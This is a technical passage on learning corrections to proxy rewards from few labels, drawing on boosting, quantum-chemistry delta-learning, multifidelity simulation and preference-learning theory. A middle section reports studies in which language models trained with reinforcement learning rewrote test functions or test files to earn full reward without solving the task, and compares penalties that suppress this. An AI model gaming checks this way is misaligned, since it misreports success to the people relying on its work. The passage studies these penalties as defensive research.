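The correlation must also hold on new cases, and checking this requires labels. Suppose the residuals on 100 labelled cases are pure noise, and the method can choose among 200 unrelated features. The best-fitting feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.29 with the noise. Adding it reduces the sum of squared residuals on the labelled cases by about 8% but makes predictions on new cases worse.

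### When the proxy is the first stage

A good proxy reduces the number of boosting rounds, which can reduce the number of labels needed. An early bound on AdaBoost's error on new cases adds a term of order $\sqrt{Td/n}$ to its error on the labelled ones, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $d$ measures the complexity of the simple rules and $n$ is the number of labels. If a proxy reduces the number of rounds from 100 to 10, this term stays the same with a tenth of the labels. However, the bound is loose. In practice, AdaBoost's error on new cases often keeps falling as rounds are added, even after it makes no mistakes on the labelled ones, so the number of rounds is not a reliable guide to the number of labels needed.

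A bad proxy can increase the number of boosting stages needed. If the grader's marks are random, the first residuals contain those random marks, and later stages have to remove them answer by answer.

A proxy built without the labels also avoids a problem with a first stage learned from them, whose residuals on those labels are too small. In the example of the fifty answers, fitting one number per answer to 100 expert marks leaves an average squared residual of 50 on those marks, but the average squared error on new marks is 150. The later stages of boosting work with these shrunken residuals. A frozen grader has not been fitted to the expert marks, so its residuals on them show how wrong it is on the other answers, as long as the labelled answers are typical.

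The closest test of this idea in boosting comes from systems that sort telephone callers' spoken requests, which have few labels before they go into service. *Boosting with prior knowledge for call classification* (2005) extends AdaBoost with prior knowledge of the application to make up for scarce training data. The extension substantially improved classification in experiments on four datasets.

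### Delta-learning in quantum chemistry

Chemists can calculate a molecule's energy with fast approximate methods or much slower accurate ones, and the fast methods already capture most of the energy. In *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015) proposed learning only the remainder. They run both a fast and an accurate calculation for each training molecule, then fit the difference with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value for a new molecule as a weighted sum over the training molecules, with more similar molecules counting for more. For a new molecule, they run only the fast calculation and add the predicted difference.

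The accurate result corresponds to the true reward, the fast approximate result to the proxy reward, and each accurate calculation to a label. One of the main targets was the heat of atomization, the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into separate atoms. Chemists usually aim for an error below 1 kcal/mol.

The table gives average errors in kcal/mol. The errors with 1,000 labels are from *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space*, a 2015 review by two of the same researchers, Ramakrishnan and von Lilienfeld. PM7 is a very fast approximate method, PBE and B3LYP are slower and usually better, and G4MP2 is the most accurate of the four and takes the most computation. The 6,095 isomers are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements.

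| Molecules | Accurate method | Cheap method | Cheap method alone | From scratch, 1,000 labels | Correction, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134,000 small organic molecules | B3LYP | PM7 | 7.2 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| 6,095 isomers | G4MP2 | PM7 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 6,095 isomers | G4MP2 | PBE | 3.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 6,095 isomers | G4MP2 | B3LYP | 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 |

The correction was better than both alternatives in every row. On the large set, learning from scratch with 1,000 labels was much worse than using PM7 with no labels, as in the example of the fifty answers.

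These are errors at an equal number of labels, so the number of labels saved has to be estimated. Beyond 1,000 labels, the error of the PM7 correction for the isomers fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, from 3.9 at 1,000 labels in the original paper to 1.7 at 5,000. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report similar rates for all their combinations of methods, and only the starting level differs. If learning from scratch improves at this rate too, it would need about 1,900 labels to match the PM7 correction with 1,000, and about 53,000 to match the B3LYP correction. The second figure is very rough because it far exceeds the number of isomers in the set. Still, the saving clearly depends on the proxy, and for PM7 it is only about a factor of two.

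They also tried improving the proxy itself by refitting PM7's parameters on up to 128 of the isomers. This gave the correction a better starting point, but the advantage disappeared beyond 1,000 labels. They attribute this to the fixed form of PM7's equations, which limits how much refitting the parameters can help.

A less accurate proxy can be the better one to correct. Ramakrishnan and colleagues predicted the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital for 7,000 molecules. ZINDO, which takes little compute, was off by 0.78 electronvolts on average, and the more sophisticated PBE0 was off by more than 2. After a correction learned from 1,000 labels, the ZINDO error was 0.23 and the PBE0 error was below 0.1. They concluded that PBE0's error varies more smoothly from molecule to molecule. A mostly constant error would produce the same pattern, because subtracting a single number would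 remove most of it.

### Where the gains shrink

The same proxy can help much more with one quantity than with another. Vinod and Zaspel (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Efficiency in Δ-ML and Multifidelity Models for Quantum Chemistry*, tested delta-learning on nine molecules in many different shapes, with 2,048 accurate calculations and the least compute-intensive available version of the same method as the proxy. For the ground-state energy, learning the correction instead of the full energy reduced the error from 11.41 to 2.54 kcal/mol. For the energy needed to reach the first excited state, the error fell from 2.54 to 1.72. For the second excited state, it barely changed, from 2.69 to 2.60.

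Average errors can also hide large individual errors that the correction barely reduces. Among the 134,000 molecules, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found one whose stability PM7 underestimated by 86 kcal/mol. The correction reduced this error to 73.9 with 1,000 labels and 58.0 with 10,000. A chemist screening molecules may be able to tolerate a few such outliers, but they matter more in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy toward cases that the proxy wrongly scores highly.

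The corrections also have to work on cases unlike the labelled ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied theirs to 3,000 new molecules, made by changing the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms in the original isomers. The correction to B3LYP, trained on 1,000 labels, had an average error of 0.8, only slightly above its earlier 0.7. The correction to PM7, trained on 5,000 labels, had an error of 3.5, double its earlier 1.7. PM7 is the cruder proxy, so its correction had more to learn, and what it learned didn't carry over as well.

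Finally, the fast calculation has to be run for every new case. Vinod and Zaspel found that for 80,000 predictions, this took more compute than was saved by needing fewer accurate calculations. Most proxy rewards take little compute per case, but the total could matter if the proxy is a large language model that has to score every outcome during training.

### Label counts from an engineering study

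Engineers face the same choice with simulations, where they call the accurate version high-fidelity and the one that needs less computing low-fidelity. Faza, Zakaria and colleagues (2026), in *On Multifidelity Neural Operator for Data-Driven PDE Predictions*, trained neural networks to predict fluid pressure in a porous, triangular region. They had 150 low-fidelity simulations and 15, 25 or 50 high-fidelity ones, which serve as the labels.

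One of their methods, a correction, trains one network on the fast simulations and a second on the difference between the accurate and fast results. Another, fine-tuning, trains a network on the fast simulations and then continues training it on the accurate ones.

They used two kinds of approximate simulation. The first solved the same equations on a coarser grid and was close to the accurate result, with an average difference of 0.026. For the second, they kept only the two dominant patterns in the accurate solutions, which raised the average difference to 0.151. The table gives the root mean squared errors, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

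| Accurate simulations | From scratch | Correction, close proxy | Correction, degraded proxy | Fine-tuning, degraded proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.227 | 0.030 | 0.323 | 0.076 |
| 25 | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.120 | 0.025 |

With the close proxy, the correction did as well with 15 accurate simulations as learning from scratch did with 50. With 50 accurate and 50 less accurate simulations, however, the correction did slightly worse than learning from scratch (0.035 against 0.031). The proxy is itself a network trained on the less accurate simulations, and 50 may have been too few to train it well.

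With the degraded proxy, the correction was worse than learning from scratch at every label count, and almost four times worse with 50 labels. The degraded proxy leaves out the fine detail, so the second network still has to learn all of it. This explains why the correction didn't help, but not why it did so much worse. Faza and colleagues suspect that poor proxy results, given to the second network as an input, interfere with its learning, but they have no theoretical justification for this. The first network's mistakes also carry over into the final prediction.

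Fine-tuning did better than learning from scratch in every setting. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in their button-pressing task, where fine-tuning stalled and a correction succeeded. In both cases, the first network learned from data that differed from the later labels, so this difference alone doesn't predict which method will work. With the close proxy, though, the correction and fine-tuning did about equally well with 15 labels.

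The degraded-proxy result fits a broader pattern. *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (2024) found that when low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulation results were poorly correlated, methods using both did about as well as methods using only high-fidelity simulations.

### Calculated labels and human labels

A chemist who runs the same accurate calculation twice gets practically the same number. Ramakrishnan and von Lilienfeld point out that a model trained on a noise-free function has negligible noise. But if each training value comes at random from one of two different formulas, the model has to be fitted to noisy data. Labels from several people with different standards are more like these mixed values.

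The predictions of kernel ridge regression are linear in the labels, so if a proxy shrinks the target to a fifth of its size without changing its shape, and the labels have no noise, the prediction errors also shrink to a fifth, however many labels there are. This is consistent with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' finding that learning rates were similar with different proxies.

With human labels, the noise does not shrink along with the quantity to be learned. Suppose that with some number of labels, a method misses a fifth of whatever it is learning, and noise in the labels adds an independent error of 0.5. If the reward has a typical size of 5 and the proxy's error a typical size of 1, the results are:

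- **Without noise:** the error is 1.0 from scratch and 0.2 with the proxy, a factor of five.
- **With noise:** the error is about 1.12 from scratch and 0.54 with the proxy, a factor of two.

The chemists' settings also assume almost noise-free labels. Vinod and Zaspel set the penalty that prevents overfitting to $10^{-10}$, so their fitted function passes almost exactly through every label. With human labels, a function fitted this way would also fit the noise in the labels.

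Noise also makes small errors hard to detect. Suppose a grader is off by the same amount $\delta$ on all answers of some kind, and the experts' marks have noise of standard deviation 1. The average difference between $n$ expert marks and the grader's marks then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A test at the 5% level reports an error when this average is more than $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ away from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, $\delta$ has to be another $0.84/\sqrt{n}$ beyond this threshold, so

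$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting an error of 1 takes about 8 labels, and detecting an error of 0.2 takes about 196. In noise-free chemistry, a single accurate calculation would reveal either error for a given molecule.

Small errors also matter less. Leaving an error of 0.2 uncorrected adds 0.04 to the squared error, while leaving an error of 1 adds 1. Subtracting the estimated error without testing whether it is real adds $1/n$ instead. For an error of 0.2, this is better on average with more than 25 labels, far fewer than a test would need to detect the error reliably. But if two outcomes have nearly the same true reward, an error of 0.2 can still decide which one the system learns to prefer.

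Noise does less damage when the correction has few parameters. *Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Based on Single Linear Regression* (2017) added random noise to accurate samples of a test function with two variables. With only four of these samples, a low-fidelity model plus a linear correction had a relative error of 9%. The test used one artificial function, so it shows that a correction can work with noisy labels but not how often it will.

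### The "delta learning hypothesis"

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) studies training language models on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, that were both written by weak models. Its "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses, $r_1 - r_2$, whereas delta-learning in chemistry estimates the error of a fast, approximate method, $r - p$.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on such pairs, with preferred responses from a model with only 3 billion parameters. The result matched training on the original Tülu 3 data, which had much better preferred responses, and scored 0.4 points higher on average. In another run, Tülu's accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 5.5 points even though the preferred responses came from a model worse than Tülu at school mathematics.

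The experiment suggests that preference data can be useful even when both responses in a pair are poor, which could make such data cheaper to produce. It does not include a proxy score or a function that corrects one, so it is not evidence about how many labels a correction needs.

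## Should the correction be added, multiplied or applied only in places?

Boosting and delta-learning add what they learn to an existing prediction, but adding is not always the simplest way to correct a proxy. Suppose teachers take marks off late essays and the automatic grader ignores lateness. If the rule is ten points off, adding −10 corrects every late essay's mark. If the rule is 10% off, the number to add depends on the mark, so multiplying by 0.9 is simpler.

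The form matters because a suitable one leaves fewer unknowns for the labels to determine.

### Five forms of correction

| Form | Corrected reward | What the labels have to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $p(x) + g(x)$ | The difference $r - p$ |
| Multiplicative | $m(x)\,p(x)$ | The ratio $r/p$ |
| Gated | $(1 - s(x))\,p(x) + s(x)\,v(x)$ | Where the proxy fails, and what to put there |
| Recalibration map | $h(p(x))$ | The average true reward at each proxy score |
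| Proxy as an input | $f(x, p(x))$ | The whole reward, with the proxy's score as an extra clue |

In the gated form, the switch $s(x)$ is 0 where the proxy is right and 1 where it is wrong. The replacement $v(x)$ can be a constant or the proxy's score minus a flat penalty.

A recalibration map $h$ takes only the proxy's score as input, so it is easy to learn. It is also one way to correct the scores of a language model judge. If a developer splits the scores into ten ranges and fits one number for each, there are only ten numbers to learn, however complicated the cases are. But two cases with the same proxy score always get the same corrected score, and if $h$ is increasing, the highest-scoring of several answers stays the highest. An increasing map can still change which system has the higher average score. Suppose one system always scores 50 and another scores 0 or 90 equally often, for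 an average of 45. If $h$ lowers 50 to 40 and leaves 0 and 90 alone, the second system moves ahead.

Giving the proxy's score to a network as an input is the most general form, since $f$ can represent any of the other four. However, nothing makes the network use the score. If the proxy is a weighted sum of 200 features and $f$ is a weighted sum of the same features plus the proxy, an ordinary least-squares fit makes the same predictions as learning from scratch. The proxy helps only if the fitting method favours solutions that use it, for example by penalising the weights on the 200 features but not the weight on the proxy.

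### A proxy on the wrong scale

Suppose the true reward is twice the proxy, $r = 2p$. An additive correction then has to learn $p$ itself, so if the proxy is a weighted sum of 200 features, the correction may have to change all 200 weights. The correction is half the size of the reward, but this saves few labels. If the noise variance is 1, the reward's weights have norm 1 and the amount of shrinkage is optimal, reaching a squared error of 0.05 takes about 3,200 labels with the additive correction and 3,800 from scratch.

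A multiplicative correction has one unknown. The least-squares estimate of the multiplier from score labels $y_i$ is

$$\hat m = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, y_i}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

and its predictions have a squared error of about $1/n$, so 20 labels are enough. A straight-line recalibration map, with a slope and an intercept, needs about 40.

Developers rarely know in advance that the scale is the only problem. They can allow for a scale error as well as other errors by fitting $a\,p(x) + g(x)$, with one number $a$ for the scale and a penalty on $g$ alone. This adds roughly one unknown to a plain additive correction. Cao and colleagues also tried the most extreme scale error, a proxy with its sign reversed, with their robot rewards.

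### An omitted cost

Now suppose that experts take $c$ points off for each factual mistake and the grader doesn't notice mistakes. With $z$ mistakes,

$$r = p - cz.$$

The additive error is $-cz$, which has one unknown coefficient. With noise variance 1, about 20 labels again reduce the squared error to 0.05. If $z$ is one of 200 recorded features and nobody knows which one matters, the thresholding method from the 200-feature example needs about 230 labels. If no recorded feature counts the mistakes, the correction has to learn to find them in the text, which may be much harder.

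A multiplicative correction has to learn the ratio $1 - cz/p$. For an answer with two mistakes at one point each, the ratio is 0.8 if the grader gave 10 points, −1 if it gave 1 point, and −19 if it gave 0.1. If the grader gave 0, the ratio is undefined, and no multiplier can turn 0 into −2. Label noise makes this worse, because dividing a label by 0.1 also multiplies its noise by ten.

This problem is smaller if the proxy's scores stay well away from zero. If they all lie between 50 and 100, for example, multiplying by $1 - cz/75$ gets the deduction wrong by at most a third.

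A recalibration map can only subtract the average penalty for mistakes at each proxy score. If mistakes are equally common at every score, the map subtracts the same amount from every answer and leaves their order unchanged. More labels do not help, because two answers with the same proxy score get the same corrected score even if one has more mistakes.

### An exploited region

The third kind of error arises when a system scores well without doing the task, as when a coding system rewarded for passing tests edits the tests. Suppose the proxy $p$ is right everywhere except in the region where this happens, and the true reward there is zero. An additive correction must then be zero outside the region and $-p$ inside it, so it has to reproduce the proxy inside the region to cancel it. With 200 features, this can mean learning 200 unknowns as well as the region's boundary.

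A gated correction with $v = 0$ only has to learn the region's boundary. The same is true of a multiplicative correction whose factor is 1 outside the region and 0 inside, since zero times any score is zero. If the true reward inside is some other constant, such as −5, the gated correction has to learn one more number, while the multiplicative factor has to equal $-5/p$ inside the region, where $p$ is the proxy score.

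A boundary can take few labels to find. Suppose an answer is an exploit whenever some measurement between 0 and 1 exceeds an unknown threshold, and an expert can always tell. Labeling a case in the middle of the undecided range halves that range, so ten labels narrow it to about a thousandth. With randomly chosen cases, the undecided range is about $2/n$ wide on average after $n$ labels, so the same precision takes about 2,000 labels. Real exploits depend on more than one measurement, and experts sometimes miss them, so the boundary usually takes more labels to find.

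For training, the correction usually only needs to make exploits score lower than honest attempts inside the region where it applies. If proxy scores run from 0 to 10, subtracting 10 from every exploit puts them all at or below zero without matching the proxy's exact error on each one.

The table shows what the labels have to determine in each case.

| Form | Wrong scale, $r = 2p$ | Omitted cost, $r = p - cz$ | Exploited region, $r = 0$ inside |
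|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | All of $p$ | One coefficient, if $z$ is on record | The boundary, and $p$ inside it |
| Multiplicative | One number | $1 - cz/p$, which is unbounded near $p = 0$ | The boundary |
| Gated | All of $p$, with the switch on everywhere | No simpler than additive | The boundary |
| Recalibration map | One slope | Only the average cost at each score | Only the share of exploits at each score |
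| Proxy as an input | One number, if the method favours the proxy | One coefficient, on the same condition | The boundary, on the same condition |

### Penalties for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what people wanted. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compares an additive and a multiplicative penalty for reward hacking. Wu and Tang used reinforcement learning to train small language models on LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could also rewrite the test function, which let them earn the full 3.5 without solving the problem.

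To detect hacking, Wu and Tang used the models' internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, with one sentence of each pair describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. The average difference in activations over 60 of these pairs gave a "shortcut" direction, and each answer's activations along this direction gave it a score. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds the average for its group of 16 answers to the same problem. When $z$ is positive, the two penalties change the reward $R$ to

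$$R - \alpha z \quad \text{(additive)}, \qquad R\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr) \quad \text{(multiplicative)},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $z$ is zero or negative, the reward stays the same.

The table gives results in percent for $\alpha = 2$. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the test function could be edited, and problem solving when it could not.

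| Model | Hacking: no penalty | Additive | Multiplicative | Solved: no penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 64.8 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 47.8 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 47.9 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 44.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 24.5 |

The multiplicative penalty did better on both measures with all four models. Wu and Tang argue this is because it takes the most from high-reward answers, which are the hacks that drive training, and almost nothing from answers that earned close to zero. The additive penalty takes the same amount regardless of reward, so it also falls on honest answers that happen to have a high shortcut score. When they trained Phi-4-mini without access to the tests, which left little hacking to suppress, the additive penalty lowered the share of problems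 solved from 15.2% to 12.7%, while the multiplicative penalty lowered it only to 15.0%.

However, the experiment does not separate the form of the penalty from its strength. At $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative penalty scales the reward by $1 - 2\sigma(z)$. This factor is negative for any positive $z$, since $\sigma(z)$ is then above one half, so the reward for every flagged hack becomes a loss. At $z = 1$, a hack that earned 3.5 ends up at about −1.6. The additive penalty leaves it at 1.5, still three times what an honest program earns if it compiles but fails.

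The gap grows as hacking spreads, because $z$ measures distance from the group's average. If 12 of the 16 answers are hacks with the same shortcut score and the other four share a lower one, $z$ is only 0.58 for each hack. The additive penalty then leaves the hack at 2.3, while the multiplicative one lowers it to about −1.

The multiplicative penalty thus behaves much like a gate, since the reward drops abruptly as soon as $z$ is positive. Its results at other strengths fit this reading. At $\alpha = 1$ the factor lies between 0 and 0.5, so a hack always keeps some of its reward, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time. At $\alpha = 2$ the rate fell to 24.9%, and it hardly changed at higher strengths. With the additive penalty, the share of problems solved was highest at $\alpha = 2$ and lower at $\alpha = 5$, so making it stronger was not a solution. Wu and Tang did not try a flat deduction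 for every flagged answer, which would have been both additive and gated.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a flat deduction. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can cheat by editing the test file or the problem itself. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass, and the penalty lowers this to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 if the tests pass but the expression is wrong. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated more than 96% of the time. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger ones working better, and the model kept improving at the real task. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on coding problems from outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on HumanEval.

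A penalty of 0.25 was enough, possibly because it left a cheat with 0.75, slightly less than honest work could earn. An honest attempt earns the model's success rate on average, and the same model reached about 0.78 when Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from its earlier training data. In Wu and Tang's setting, Phi-4-mini solved only about 15% of its problems when trained without access to the tests, so an honest attempt earned less than 1 on average, while a hack earned 3.5. By this rough calculation, a penalty had to take away more than 2.5, and the additive one took away only 2 at $z = 1$.

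Neither experiment measures how many labels each form of correction needs. Wu and Tang derived their shortcut direction from sentence pairs, without human judgements of the programs. In Countdown-Code, cheating always involves changing a file, so comparing the files detects it and the switch doesn't have to be learned. When an exploit leaves no such trace, people have to label examples of it.

### What comparisons cannot determine

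For language models, the shared constant that cancels out of comparisons can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare responses to the same prompt. *ADPO* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, includes a lemma that subtracting any function of the prompt alone from the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. A language model's policy gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. So if a grader scores every answer to an easy question too high by the same amount, the error changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

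The policy stays the same because of how training uses the reward. A common training objective rewards good responses but penalises departures from a reference model. Its solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

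If the correction is multiplied rather than added, adding a constant to every proxy score can change which response ranks higher. Suppose two responses have proxy scores of 3 and 1, and the correction halves the first score and leaves the second unchanged. The corrected scores are 1.5 and 1, so the first response ranks higher. If every proxy score is ten points higher, the corrected scores are 6.5 and 11, and the second response ranks higher. The effect of a multiplicative correction therefore depends on where the proxy's zero lies, even though comparisons contain no information about the zero of the true reward.

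Comparisons also can't determine the scale of the reward separately from the labellers' noise. A more general version of the Bradley–Terry model includes a number $k$ for how consistently people choose the better outcome:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Doubling every reward and halving $k$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If people choose an answer 88% of the time when its proxy reward is one unit higher, the true reward may be twice the proxy with $k = 1$, or equal to the proxy with $k = 2$. Collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish these cases.

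As a result, a perfect proxy can appear to have a large error. Suppose a grader gives exactly the right marks out of 100, and people choose the better of two answers 73% of the time when they are ten marks apart. This means $k = 0.1$. A model that uses the difference in marks as an offset with a fixed coefficient of 1 predicts that they will choose the better answer 99.995% of the time. To fit the data, an additive correction has to equal $-0.9p$, which is as complicated as the grader. Estimating the coefficient from the comparisons solves the problem with one extra unknown:

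$$\log \frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = a\,(p_1 - p_2) + (g_1 - g_2).$$

The unknown scale is often harmless, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, which developers have to tune anyway. The scale matters when they combine the learned reward with something measured in fixed units, such as a cost in money. They then also need some score labels from experts who all use the same scale.

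A gated correction also depends on which pairs people compare. The comparisons provide information about how much to deduct for an exploit only if some pairs contain one exploit and one honest outcome.

### Correcting a policy instead of a score

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) studies a proxy that is a policy. Its example is a medical question-answering system with a few comparisons from experienced doctors and many from student doctors. Training on the students' comparisons gives the proxy policy, and the experienced doctors' comparisons define the true policy. Training on the two sets pooled together gives a policy close to the proxy, because the students' comparisons far outnumber the experienced doctors'.

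They prove that the proxy reduces the number of expert comparisons under four conditions:

1. The two policies group prompts in the same way. Two prompts get the same distribution of responses from the true policy exactly when they get the same distribution from the proxy policy.
2. Every distribution of responses that the true policy uses also appears somewhere in the proxy policy. The student doctors can give all the advice that the experts give, though perhaps to the wrong patients.
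3. A small number $D$ of coordinates is enough to describe these distributions, and nearby coordinates correspond to similar distributions, and vice versa.
4. The true response cannot change much faster than the proxy response. If two prompts get similar responses from the proxy policy, they get fairly similar ones from the true policy.

Under these conditions, the proxy's response to a prompt is enough to work out the true response. The correction is therefore a recalibration map that takes a whole distribution of responses instead of one score.

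Zhu and colleagues use this to split the proxy policy into three parts. An encoder $\tau$ turns the prompt into $D + 1$ weights that add up to one, a matrix $\Theta$ turns the weights into coordinates, and a decoder $\phi$ turns the coordinates into a distribution of responses. The true policy uses the same three parts, with one more function $A$, the adapter, between the encoder and the matrix:

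$$\pi_{proxy}(x) = \phi\bigl(\Theta\,\tau(x)\bigr), \qquad \pi_{true}(x) = \phi\bigl(\Theta\,A(\tau(x))\bigr).$$

The developer first fits $\tau$, $\Theta$ and $\phi$ to the students' comparisons, then freezes them and fits only the adapter to the experts' comparisons.

Leaving out logarithmic factors and some constants, the number of expert comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy is of the order of

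$$\frac{D}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{96\,L\sqrt{D}}{\epsilon}\right)^{D} \text{ with the proxy}, \qquad \frac{D'}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{48\,L\,E\sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon}\right)^{D'} \text{ without it}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed gap between the average loss on the labelled comparisons and on new ones, $L$ limits how fast the policy can change, and $E$ is a constant that Zhu and colleagues assume to be much larger than 1. $D'$ is the dimension of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each prompt when there is no proxy. The dimension appears in the exponent because the proof divides the space into small boxes, as in the earlier calculation for smooth functions. The adapter works in a space of dimension $D$, which they assume to be much smaller than $D'$.

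These formulas give unrealistically large label counts. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adapter formula gives 96,000 comparisons for $D = 1$ and about 370 million for $D = 2$. The formula for learning without the proxy gives more than $10^{34}$ for a ten-dimensional embedding, even with $E = 1$. Both formulas are upper bounds, and Zhu and colleagues do not prove that learning without the proxy needs close to the larger number.

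The guarantee for the adapter also assumes that the developer knows $\tau$, $\Theta$ and $\phi$ exactly. Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is far more proxy data than expert data. But the encoder stays frozen while the adapter learns, so the experts' comparisons can't correct even the encoder's small errors. Bastani's theorem, by contrast, allows for noise in the estimated proxy weights.

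The most demanding condition is that the two policies group prompts in the same way. In the medical example, the expert orders a blood test for a patient with morning headaches, because a headache that comes on after lying down can be serious. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers. A student who misses the importance of the time of day would probably give the same advice to a patient with evening headaches, whom the expert would treat differently. The proxy policy then gives one response where the true policy gives two, so no adapter can separate the patients. If the student's advice differs very slightly between them, an adapter exists, but it has to be very steep, and the bound grows with $L^D$. Zhu and colleagues expect their conditions to fail for crowd workers without medical training.

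In a poster for the 2025 conference where the paper appeared, Zhu and colleagues reduce the four conditions to three. They drop the requirement that the groups match exactly and keep only a limit on how fast the true response changes relative to the proxy response. The proxy policy may now make distinctions that the true policy ignores, but it must still make every distinction the true policy makes.

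The 2024 preprint contains no experiments and describes them as ongoing work. The poster adds a synthetic example with prompts of five random numbers, three possible responses and $D = 1$. The proxy is the true policy with all log-odds divided by five. This is a pure scale error that a single multiplier would correct, so it is an easy case for an adapter. The 2025 abstract by Zhu and colleagues describes the conditions and the model design but mentions no experimental results.

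## When is the error as hard to learn as the reward?

Correcting a proxy saves few or no labels if the proxy carries no information about the reward, if its error has as many unknowns as the reward, or if the labels don't cover the cases where the proxy is wrong. Some of these problems are easy to fix, and some affect learning the full reward just as badly.

### A proxy with no information

Suppose a grader gives every answer 60 marks. Its error is $r(x) - 60$. The 60 cancels when two answers are compared, so learning the correction from comparisons is the same task as learning the reward from scratch.

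A grader that gives random marks is worse than none. Let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy, and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance of the error is

$$\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_p^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_p.$$

If the proxy and the reward have equal variance, the error has a lower variance than the reward only when their correlation $\rho$ is above one half. At $\rho = 0.3$, the error's variance is 1.4 times the reward's.

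A developer can avoid an error that varies more than the reward by multiplying the proxy by a coefficient estimated from the labels. A linear model that takes the proxy's score as an extra input does the same. With the best coefficient, the remaining variance is $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_r^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the reward, and this is never more than the reward's variance, $\sigma_r^2$.

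Estimating the coefficient also takes labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates how much this matters in a simpler problem, estimating an average from a few labels and many proxy scores. Earlier work had shown that, with enough labels, a method with a fitted coefficient is never worse than using labels alone, however bad the proxy. *No Free Lunch* shows that with $n$ labels and normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between proxy scores and labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels and 0.1 with 102.

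A standard formula gives the same threshold. Fitting one coefficient multiplies the variance by $(n-2)/(n-3)$, and the proxy multiplies it by $1-\rho^2$. With 27 labels, a proxy with $\rho = 0$ increases the variance by only about 4%.

### An error in every feature

In the 200-feature example, a proxy with five wrong weights reduced the number of labels needed from 4,000 to about 1,160. If all 200 weights are wrong by large amounts, the correction has 200 unknowns and again needs about 4,000 labels.

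A better method would not greatly change this. *A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models whose weights lie within a known distance of the proxy's. For uncorrelated features and exactly known proxy weights, the error of its best estimator reduces to the formula for optimal shrinkage, $B^2V/(B^2+V)$, where $B$ is the norm of the proxy error's weights and $V = 200/n$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below about 1/26 of this value. As labels accumulate, the formula approaches $200/n$, the error of learning from scratch.

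Learning from scratch is a stronger competitor if the reward itself uses only a few features. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, assume that $s$ of the reward's $d$ weights are non-zero and that the absolute errors of the proxy's weights add up to at most $h$. With unlimited proxy data, the best achievable squared error is of the order of

$$\min\left(\frac{s \ln d}{n},\; h\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}},\; h^2\right).$$

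The three terms correspond to learning from scratch, learning a correction, and using the proxy alone. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method beats the smallest term by more than a constant factor.

For example, with 1,000 features, 50 non-zero weights and 10,000 labels, and ignoring constants, the proxy alone is best if $h$ is below 0.03, and learning from scratch is best if $h$ is above 1.3. A correction helps only between those values. At $h = 0.5$, its squared error is about 0.013, compared with 0.035 for learning from scratch.

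### A proxy more complicated than the reward

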